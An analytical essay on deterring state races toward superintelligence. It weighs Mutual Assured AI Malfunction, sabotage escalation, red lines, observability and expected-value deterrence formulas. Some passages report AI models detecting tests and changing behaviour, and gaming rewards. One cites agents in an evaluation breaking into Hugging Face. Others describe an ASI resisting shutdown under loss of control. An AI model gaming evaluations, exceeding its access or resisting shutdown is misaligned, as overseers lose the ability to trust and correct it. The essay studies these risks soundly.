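# Deterring superintelligence development when some actors believe they can win the race

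## The race to superintelligence and what it takes to deter a government

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI, not yet built, that would far exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategically important ones such as designing weapons or breaking into an enemy's networks. Some strategists think a race to build ASI would be so dangerous that governments should prevent it by threatening any state that tries to build ASI alone with sabotage, or with some other penalty large enough to make the attempt not worthwhile. Both sides made threats of this kind throughout the Cold War, and a large literature explains when they succeed. They succeed against people who weigh the threat against what they hope to gain. A convinced racer is a government or company that keeps pursuing ASI because it believes it can win and control the result, and so gives little weight to the risk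 of catastrophe. Because such an actor hopes to gain almost everything, it is far from clear that a threat can deter it.

Researchers usually place artificial general intelligence (AGI) before ASI. AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think ASI may follow soon after AGI and could be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

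As of late 2026, a few researchers maintain that AGI already exists. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, play a crucial role in building new AI. Leading models can often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. They also break rules to get reward. In July 2026, agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. President Donald Trump insists that the United States leads China in AI and will stay ahead.

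### How a lead could become decisive

The case for expecting a single winner rests on a feedback loop. AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which give more help with the next generation, and the human share of the work shrinks. If it shrinks to nothing, AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers, each generation building the next. This is called intelligence recursion, and the very fast rise in ability that might follow is called an "intelligence explosion." Hardware and money are also part of the loop, since better AI could help design chips and produce them at scale, and it attracts investment.

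If two projects are six months apart and work at the same speed, the follower stays six months behind. But if the leader automates its research and goes ten times faster, then in the six months before the follower does the same, the leader completes work that would have taken five years at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, but starts five years behind by that measure. These figures are illustrative, though a tenfold acceleration is not an outlandish guess. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds to a similar claim, that technological progress in general would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks.

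A lead that grew in this way might become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist its holder. The holder might be able to find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. But the lead might not grow that large. The leader would still have to procure and manufacture new weapons, which takes time however good the designs are, and spies might pass the leader's methods to a rival early on.

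In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even ASI would probably not undo nuclear deterrence. He reasons that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right without a realistic test, while the threatened state could add decoys or smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities. Fearon makes a strong case about ASI's capabilities, but leaders act on what they fear it could do, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume.

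### Defeat, war and loss of control

At most one side can win such a race, and each side has to consider that it may lose. The winner's decisive advantage would force the loser to live on the winner's terms, with no later chance to catch up. The winner's own citizens might not be safe either, because the tools that let a government coerce and manipulate foreigners would work just as well for a dictator at home.

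War could break out before anyone wins the race. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no good way to measure AI capability, so two rivals might each conclude that they would win a war. A government that saw itself falling behind might also launch a preventive attack to forestall a later danger. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which gives China and the United States a reason to fight over it.

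Another possible outcome is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but good behaviour in training reveals little about a system's goals, because many different goals can produce it and then lead to quite different behaviour afterwards. An ASI with the wrong goal might harm people without any malice, by using up resources they need. It would also have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. The likelihood of losing control is disputed, but a race increases it because each competitor has less time for safety research, more reason for secrecy and a constant temptation to skip precautions that a rival may be skipping too.

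Loss of control differs strategically from the other risks of the race. Defeat harms the loser, but an ASI that escapes its makers' control harms everyone, including whoever built it. That risk would make actors close to winning less eager to continue if they believed it was real.

### Punishment, denial and compellence

*Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) tries to combine two ideas that strategists had mostly treated separately: defence, which reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, and deterrence, which changes the enemy's intentions by persuading him not to try. The distinction matters for AI because destroying a rival's data centre is different from persuading a rival not to build one, even though the same missile might serve either purpose.

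Deterrence takes two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm whoever commits the act, as when a shopkeeper promises to prosecute thieves. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when the shopkeeper bolts the goods to the counter. *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* (Yamashita) describes the trade-off Snyder saw between them. Punishment threatens greater damage, but the target has more reason to doubt that it will come, because the punisher would often suffer retaliation. Denial threatens less damage but is easier to believe. Snyder thought that no perfectly sharp line divides the two, and this holds for AI, since a cyberattack that ruins months of training denies the rival its model and also costs it a great deal of money.

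Both forms aim to keep someone from starting. Getting someone to stop is harder, and the economist Thomas Schelling called it compellence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he explains the difference with two cars. If I park across your path, I only have to sit there, and you decide whether to collide. If you want me to move, you must drive at me fast enough that only I can prevent the crash, and I must believe that you can't brake. Someone who deters can wait indefinitely, while someone who compels has to act first, set a deadline, and often keep up the pressure until the other side gives way.

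Schelling also noticed that a threat against something already under way is much like compellence, even if whoever makes it calls it deterrence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of ASI. Because AI research is already under way, MAIM could count as deterrence only if everyone recognised some line that nobody had yet crossed. Schelling warned that even a demand to "stop" can be ambiguous when an activity is complex and hard to observe.

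Attempts at compellence have usually failed, even when the stronger state made them. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the count, and that stronger states in general have got what they demanded in only 36 percent of attempts. These figures come from ordinary disputes between states, and nobody has a comparable sample for AI, but they count against assuming that a powerful state can get its way just by making threats.

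One reason for the poor record is that a threat contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that he will live if he stands still. This promise, called an assurance, is a credible commitment that an actor who complies will not suffer for it or be exploited by others. Pauly describes how Iraq, under pressure after the 1991 Gulf War, destroyed its weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, though it never fully disclosed the programmes. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein chose defiance, telling his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

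Steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of restraint less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. In the theory in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, the credibility of that promise depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. In an AI race, before a government halts its ASI project, it must believe that the attacks will end and that the state threatening it won't secretly finish its own ASI.

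### When a threat works

A threat can succeed only if four things are true. The state making it must be able to carry it out. The threat must be credible, meaning the target expects the state to follow through if defied. The state must communicate what it forbids, and what it will do in response, to someone who can understand the message and control the target's actions. And the target must prefer complying to defying the threat.

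Strategists have given most of their attention to credibility. Schelling's advice was to get into a position where one cannot back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. But a perfectly credible threat can fail on the target's preferences, and a little arithmetic shows how. Yamashita reproduces a formula that the political scientist Alexander George developed, under which deterrence is likely to succeed when the target believes that

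p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability of retaliation, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage it risks and B is the benefit it expects if no retaliation comes. If B is 100 and C and R add up to 50, deterrence requires p to be above two-thirds. If B rises to 1,000, p has to exceed 95 percent.

George's formula treats holding back as free. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, has the target compare the expected value of defying with the expected value of complying, and complying has costs of its own, such as what opponents will do next and how people at home will take it. Write L for the loss that the target expects from holding back, and the condition becomes

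p(C + R) > (1 − p)B + L

If a target would gain 100 by defying a threat without retaliation, lose 50 if retaliation followed, and lose 40 by complying, the probability of retaliation must exceed 93 percent to deter it. Once the loss from complying reaches 50, even certain retaliation will not deter the target, because complying would be at least as bad as being punished.

Schaub also warns about threatening an adversary who had no plan to act. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to deter an American invasion that he believed was coming, and this brought on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Threatening a government that was not racing to build superintelligence could similarly persuade it that it should race.

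### Four beliefs that make up confidence in winning

A government or company that thinks it can win may hold any of four separate beliefs: that it will get to ASI first, that it can control the result, that losing would be intolerable, or that the threat against it will fail or is a bluff. Expecting to arrive first and keep control raises the benefit in George's formula. Fear of losing makes holding back look worse, and doubting the threat lowers the estimated probability of retaliation or the damage expected from it.

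Fear of losing can drive actors to race even if they have no confidence that they will win. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three fear that officials who reason this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

An example shows why it is useful to distinguish the beliefs. Suppose a man is driving to buy a house that the seller will give to the first person who arrives with a deposit, and another buyer is on the way. The police have closed the quickest road, which crosses an icy pass, but he moves the barrier and drives on.

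A government may race to build superintelligence because it is sure it will win. In that case, evidence that a rival is about to win will deter it. It may instead think it can control the technology, in which case it needs to experience a loss of control while the stakes are low, or see a more capable developer fail. If it believes that losing the race would threaten its survival, neither the odds of winning nor the danger of the technology will weigh much with it, since a poor chance of survival is better than none. It needs an arrangement that lets both sides slow down without forfeiting their chance, or another way to secure its future. If it expects no one to enforce limits on development, or expects enforcers to let it continue, the remedy is visible enforcement that can stop it.

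The best way to deter a government from racing to superintelligence depends on which belief is driving it. If it believes it can win, better information about where its rivals stand may change its mind. If it believes it can control superintelligence, it needs evidence that developers cannot yet control what they build. If it believes coming second would be unbearable, it needs terms that would make second place acceptable. If it doubts that a threat will be carried out, it needs to see that its rivals are able and willing to act. A remedy aimed at the wrong belief may do nothing. For example, a harsher penalty won't deter a government that doesn't expect to face it. The wrong remedy may also do harm, because news that a rival is ahead could persuade a government that merely hopes to win to drop out, but push one that can't accept losing to race faster.

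## How threats of sabotage are meant to stop a rival's project

The most developed proposal for deterring a bid for superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect any state that sees a rival seeking sole control of superintelligence to sabotage the project before the rival can finish it. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain by trying.

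"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers can already cripple each other's projects and would do so if they were frightened enough, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. It also recommends that governments make the arrangement explicit, because an improvised version would be more dangerous. The paper states that it does not advocate attacks.

### From espionage to strikes

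The process starts with spying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that intelligence agencies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, and military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on them. Both do such work even when the stakes are low. The targets are also easy to spot because frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres.

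A government that finds a rival's project then has to judge whether the project threatens its own country's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think a superintelligence project does so whether or not the rival keeps control of what it builds, so the government doesn't need to predict which will happen before deciding to act. A promise of peaceful use wouldn't help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for example, that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia.

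Next the government tells the rival which activities it won't tolerate and what it may do about them. If the rival carries on, the government climbs an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses that gives the rival a chance to stop after each one. The ladder rises from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattack, then physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

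A saboteur has good reasons to escalate gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that doing so gives the rival time to back down. The saboteur may also not know whether mild measures are enough until it has tried them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if verbal warnings have failed, a limited attack can itself show the rival that it has crossed a line.

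The lower part of the ladder is deterrence by denial, and the top is deterrence by punishment. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that a delay won't deter a state that hopes for world dominance. If so, deterrence would have to rely on the threats at the top of the ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

### Why MAIM relies on pre-emption

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because the other could absorb the blow and still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike wipes out the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

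V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. To justify a strike, the prize would have to exceed 1,020 if the chance of disarming the enemy were even, and 9,100 if it were one in ten. A state with a well-protected arsenal can therefore safely wait, since its enemy has little reason to strike.

A state that waits while its rival completes ASI may have nothing left to retaliate with. The paper assumes that a leader who builds and controls AGI would dominate the follower completely, and that if the leader lost control, both would be ruined. If this is right, a threat to respond afterwards is worthless, so any attack has to come before the project succeeds. The follower has less need to attack early if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive ASI.

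Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently. They describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But strategists normally call an attack pre-emptive only when it forestalls another attack that seems imminent. An attack against a danger that may arise later is preventive, and the original paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage". The distinction matters because self-defence is much easier to plead against an imminent attack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that other states could consider it an act of war. Few governments see AI research that way now, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes better.

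Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable act, the victim can see it coming, and it knows who is responsible. Its retaliatory forces would very probably survive and very probably reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI lacks the unmistakable act, the visibility, the easy attribution and the shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three.

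Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics shouldn't judge a system of pre-emption by the requirements of retaliation. Sabotage can ruin a project even if nobody knows who did it, and the saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. This answers some of the critics' objections. But attribution still matters if the milder steps of escalation are meant as warnings, because a developer who mistakes sabotage for an ordinary technical failure won't learn that anyone wants the project stopped.

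A saboteur also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage would have to take that risk into account, so nuclear weapons might protect the project that MAIM is supposed to stop.

### Proposals to make the threat more stable

Hendrycks and his co-authors want rival governments to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They want states to build data centres away from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and to maintain cyberattack capabilities good enough that missiles remain a last resort. Governments would also learn to distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Inspections, some aided by AI, would gradually supplement espionage. Hendrycks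 and Khoja see this arrangement as a way to delay superintelligence for some years while states build something easier to verify.

Threats of sabotage can work only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so MAIM's proponents advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. According to Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing advanced AI, yet weak enough for foreign governments to see what is going on and interfere. They think the situation is stable only while both visibility and the potential for sabotage are high. Both probably are while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

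Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable. A developer that improved its security for ordinary commercial reasons could therefore push a worried rival towards threatening such strikes.

Other strategists favor resilience over vulnerability to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict over AI by making the systems that support AI more resilient, an idea they take from the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. The Cold War is an ambiguous precedent because each superpower protected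 its retaliatory forces but left its cities exposed. An ASI project is valuable and hard to move, like a city, but it is also what the other side fears, like a weapon. It isn't obvious whether leaving it exposed would calm a rival or tempt it to attack.

### Intelligence recursion as a redline

A threat needs a redline, a stated or understood threshold that triggers a response when crossed. The main candidate is intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They choose this line because recursion is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one. Humans would also be supervising least during recursion, so that is when a developer could most easily lose control.

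Critics object that nobody could tell when a project had crossed the line into fully autonomous research, because automation comes by degrees. If AI systems do half of a laboratory's research this year, four-fifths next year and nearly all of it the year after, no single step looks like grounds for an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, because the other side takes what it wants in slices too thin to fight over. A laboratory could also keep a few people nominally in charge and deny that it had crossed the line. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of AI improving AI were arguably already visible in the work of coding agents.

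Moving the line to an earlier stage of AI development doesn't remove the problem. MIRI observes that abilities tend to improve together, so a model built to write commercial software will probably also be better at AI research. A model's abilities can also grow after training when people give it better tools. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge all this from outside.

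MIRI also objects that recursion is too late a point at which to intervene. Once automated researchers are at work, little may separate permitted research from a decisive weapon, and some people think the recursion could happen too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between recursion and ASI, which they consider plenty of time. But the time available for sabotage is shorter than the recursion. Suppose recursion would take eight months to produce ASI. If spies need three months to notice it and leaders need two to agree on a response, three months remain to warn the rival, try mild measures and see whether they have worked. Escalating gradually is safer, but in a fast recursion it might leave no time for the most severe measures.

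MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, and stopping there would leave a wide margin before anything dangerous happened. But it would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, because the same chips have harmless uses.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO countries have published no rule for when they will shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure they never would.

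These examples show that an ambiguous threat can deter, but they involve acts that everyone recognises as hostile. A pilot who enters another country's airspace knows that this is a provocation, while an engineer who automates one more kind of experiment may not see it as one. The engineer's employer also profits from every step, whereas a state gains very little by probing the threshold for nuclear retaliation. Ambiguity might lead a cautious government to stay well short of the threshold and a sceptical one to assume that there isn't one. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work, and they rely on continuing talks to make it clearer.

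### The difficulty of observing progress

Even if two governments agree on a red line, each must be able to tell when the other has crossed it. Arnold (2025) describes two possible mistakes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or it might miss an important new kind of model and discover too late that China had won the race.

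Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but counting them reveals little about improvements in algorithms. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and it is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spies close enough to detect a rival's bid for ASI are also close enough to steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which they intend to do.

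Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms if real bids for ASI are rare. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that analysts assess 1,000 suspicious developments, of which 50 belong to a real bid. They correctly flag 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. That makes 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if a government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would be unnecessary. Demanding stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms but cause analysts to miss more real bids.

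Arnold fears that the uncertainty could reinforce itself. If each side thinks the other may attack on suspicion alone, each has a reason to attack first. A state that wants to avoid sabotage also has a reason to hide its progress or spread false reports that it is behind, which makes its rival even less certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that inspections and agreed signals would at least reduce mistakes. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make rivals easier to see. But their reply doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter rivals, because a developer who expects to escape notice has little reason to stop.

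Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government without inspectors in place can't be sure whether its rival has crossed the line that would justify carrying out the threat. Espionage could partly solve this problem. A threat based on imperfect intelligence might still win some access, and better access would make later threats more accurate, though the first threats would be the most likely to rest on a mistake.

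### Delaney's estimate

In his essay on ASI deterrence, Delaney tries to estimate the probability of the whole sequence. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur, though he thinks the same logic applies to other pairs of rivals. Russia might have even more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete. He divides the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

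| Premise | Delaney's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American ASI to disempower it almost completely | 70% | 70% |
| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | about 25% |

Delaney uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Chinese Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power. China would have reason to expect this if an intelligence explosion seemed likely to give the United States a decisive advantage, or to produce an ASI that nobody controlled. But China may not notice the danger in time if progress is too fast, and the United States may never get far enough ahead to be a danger if progress is too slow. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to ASI. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect policymakers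 to dismiss ASI as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which makes preventive war less likely.

If China does expect to be disempowered, it has a strong motive to act, because earlier American promises might not bind a United States that nobody could resist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that America's adversaries could be worried enough to consider preventive conflict, even though the powers that advanced AI might confer are speculative. Delaney notes that China might still hold back because it fears escalation, hopes to catch up by stealing or copying American models, and would be going far outside current norms by attacking civilian data centres.

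He thinks the United States would probably back down because its public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Backing down would be easier if China agreed to slow its own AI development at the same time, which would provide the assurance that coercion needs. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. They might also refuse to back down because they don't want to look weak.

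Delaney multiplies the three probabilities to get his estimate of about 25 percent. He defines success modestly, as a delay of at least six months and quite possibly much longer. In April 2025 he and Wildeford estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States, so a delay of that length might let China catch up without preventing anyone from building ASI later.

The calculation also doesn't quite match this definition. Delaney counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by six months, so his figures put the chance of such a delay at 42 percent, whatever the United States does next. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives in. Delaney recognises that the United States might expect sabotage and never start to race, which would be deterrence in its purest form, but neither figure includes this possibility.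 The 25 percent is therefore too low as an estimate of how often the threat would work.

Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent. He doesn't have to, since he could multiply conditional probabilities instead, but those are hard to estimate. The 60 percent chance that the United States backs down has to be the chance given that China has already chosen to attack, and, as Delaney notes, China would consider the likely reaction when choosing. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious, with a 90 percent chance of backing down, or stubborn, with a 30 percent chance. China can tell which, and attacks 80 percent of the time against a cautious government and 40 percent against a stubborn one. Both averages are still 60 percent, but China now attacks mostly when the United States is likely to back down, so the overall estimate rises from 25 to 29 percent.

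Another connection between the probabilities lowers the estimate. If China believes that ASI would give the United States a decisive advantage, American leaders may well believe it too, and so have more to gain by continuing. If that reduced their chance of backing down from 60 to 40 percent, the estimate would fall to 17 percent. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. It would be 12.5 percent if all three probabilities were 50 percent, and 51 percent if all three were 80 percent.

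Delaney puts the chance that the United States backs down at 60 percent, assuming its leaders dread war and would be content for both countries to remain powerful. Leaders who were sure that they could win and control the result would see much less reason to back down. If the chance were 10 percent and nothing else changed, Delaney's overall estimate would drop to about 4 percent. This conviction might have the same effect even if only company leaders held it, since private companies make many of the decisions about American AI. Delaney treats the country as a single actor only for simplicity. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences if it anticipated a robust response. If the United States did, China would find that its first limited attacks had changed nothing, and would have to either accept an American superintelligence or attack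 harder.

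## How confidence in winning changes the response to a threat

A government that keeps racing after a rival's first attacks may have rationally decided that the threat is too small to outweigh the prize. The more confident it is of winning, the more easily it will reach that conclusion. An inequality can illustrate this by separating the beliefs that a threat has to overcome, although nobody can measure the quantities in it.

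Suppose an actor attaches these values to the possible outcomes:

- v is what it expects from racing if nobody interferes.
- r is what restraint is worth to it.
- z is what it has left if someone stops its project.
- K is any penalty on top of losing the project.

Let m be the chance, in the actor's own estimation, that someone will stop it. Racing is then worth (1 − m)v + m(z − K), and the actor races if this is more than r. Rearranging gives

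m < (v − r) / (v − z + K)

The logic is the same as in George's formula, but this version separates the loss of the project from any further punishment.

Winning the race and keeping control of the result has a value of 1, and losing the race or losing control has a value of 0. A government that gives itself a 75 percent chance of finishing first, and an 80 percent chance of keeping control if it does, would put v at 0.6. Suppose it values both restraint and a wrecked project at 0.2. If its rival threatens only to wreck the project, K is 0 and the right-hand side equals 1, so the government will race unless it is certain the rival will succeed. It loses nothing by trying, because it values a wrecked project as much as restraint.

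Suppose the rival also threatens something worse, such as an attack on the power grid, so that K is 0.4. Failure would leave the government at −0.2, and a 50 percent chance of failure would be enough to deter it.

If the same government grows more confident and puts both of its chances at 95 percent, v rises to about 0.9 and m has to reach 64 percent. That increase is smaller than one might expect, and even complete certainty of winning would raise m only to 67 percent. But people who are sure of victory may also think the prize is bigger, which makes the same penalty seem smaller by comparison. If the government's estimate of K falls from 0.4 to 0.1, m has to reach 88 percent.

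Changing the value of restraint, r, has a much larger effect. If v returns to 0.6 and K to 0.4 but r rises to 0.5, a 12.5 percent chance of failure is enough to deter the government, because it now gains less by succeeding and loses more by failing. If the government instead thinks its rival would use a pause to win, so that r falls to 0, the chance of failure has to reach 75 percent, even though the government is no more confident than it was at the start.

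The actor's estimate of m depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to notice the project in time, dare to attack it, and succeed. If a government gives each of these an 80 percent chance, m is 51 percent, which is just enough to deter it when v is 0.6 and K is 0.4. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the rival will dare, m falls to 32 percent and the government races. It could easily find reasons for doubt. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and striking data centres instead would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

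Mazarr adds that a side that reached superintelligence before an attack arrived could prevent the attack. An actor that expects to be fast therefore has a higher v and a lower m, and a threat might lead it to go even faster.

### Why losing the project may be a weak threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised an objection to MAIM that fits the case where K is 0. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, halting an AI programme would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses the programme either way. If they are right, r equals z and no threat short of certainty will work, however confident the government is of winning, as long as it prefers an unhindered race to restraint.

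Restraint and sabotage may not leave a state equally well off. A government that stops voluntarily keeps its chips and can use them for something harmless, while a missile strike would destroy them. The government may also get something in return, such as a matching pause by its rival. If sabotage would leave it with 0.1 and restraint with 0.3, m has to reach only 60 percent, without any further penalty. But a project that runs for years before anyone interferes has probably already produced useful models, so racing until someone intervenes could leave a state better off than never starting, especially if the saboteur destroys little hardware.

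David Abecassis makes a similar objection in MIRI's analysis, but he starts from the weakness of sabotage, which he expects only to delay a project. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. AI hardware varies in design and belongs to different operators, who could turn off the power once they noticed an attack. In tabletop exercises, Abecassis has often seen American and Chinese players sabotage each other's projects and then carry on more slowly. Even missile strikes have not stopped AI development in any exercise he has seen, though he admits that the sample is small.

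Sabotage that only delays a project leaves most of the prize within reach. If the government in the example thinks a sabotaged project would still be worth 0.5, even certain sabotage won't deter it unless the additional penalty is more than 0.3. With a penalty of 0.4, m has to reach 80 percent to deter it.

The broader punishment that Abecassis thinks necessary would lower the m required for deterrence, but heavier threats are harder to believe, as Snyder recognized. With v at 0.6 and both r and z at 0.2, tripling the punishment K from 0.4 to 1.2 lowers the required m from 50 to 25 percent. If the government puts m at 40 percent for the smaller threat and 20 percent for the larger one, neither will deter it.

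Abecassis also argues that threats might work better than this arithmetic suggests, because governments are often averse to risk. A government that expected to lose a massive investment or start a war might hold back even if the expected value favoured racing. Risk aversion helps deterrence only if failure would be worse than restraint, because otherwise even a cautious government loses nothing by trying. Abecassis adds that fear or ambition could lead officials to accept risks they would normally refuse. A cautious government might also let private companies keep racing because it sees stopping as the riskier choice, fearing that intervention would spoil its chance of winning.

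### What a threat can do to a racer who won't stop

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing anyone from building ASI. Even if a rival pursued ASI at all costs, they argue, it would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. Other states could push the rival towards safer methods by reserving their most severe threats for especially dangerous ones, such as intelligence recursion. And if the rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate despite a series of escalating responses, other states would know what it intended and could justify stronger measures.

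The argument about safer methods is the most persuasive. Suppose a confident racer can choose between recursion, with v at 0.9 and m at 60 percent, and a slower method, with v at 0.7 and m at 20 percent. If z is 0.2 and K is 0.4, recursion is worth 0.24 to the racer and the slower method 0.52. Both are better than restraint at 0.2, so the racer still races, but the threat makes it choose the slower method. Everyone benefits if that method is less likely to end in a loss of control, even if the racer never worried about that risk. However, the racer would return to recursion if it could lower m below about 35 percent by hiding the work.

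How much the threat slows the racer depends on the cost of protection. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect mutual deterrence to slow both sides, which would give safety researchers more time. But they also think well-funded projects might use large numbers of AIs to fix security flaws. Protection would then get cheaper as AI improved, and the threat would slow the racer least in the final stages, when delay would be most valuable.

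Delaney describes a kind of sabotage that might be harder to defend against. China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or merely claim that it had, and the United States might then be unable to trust those models for military purposes. Unlike a threat to destroy data centres, this would reduce the value of winning. It would work less well on a government convinced it could control its AI, because that government might dismiss the claim as a bluff.

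Fortification is weaker evidence of a rival's intentions than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure to discourage a first strike. He recommends this as part of a policy of restraint, but a Chinese analyst might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

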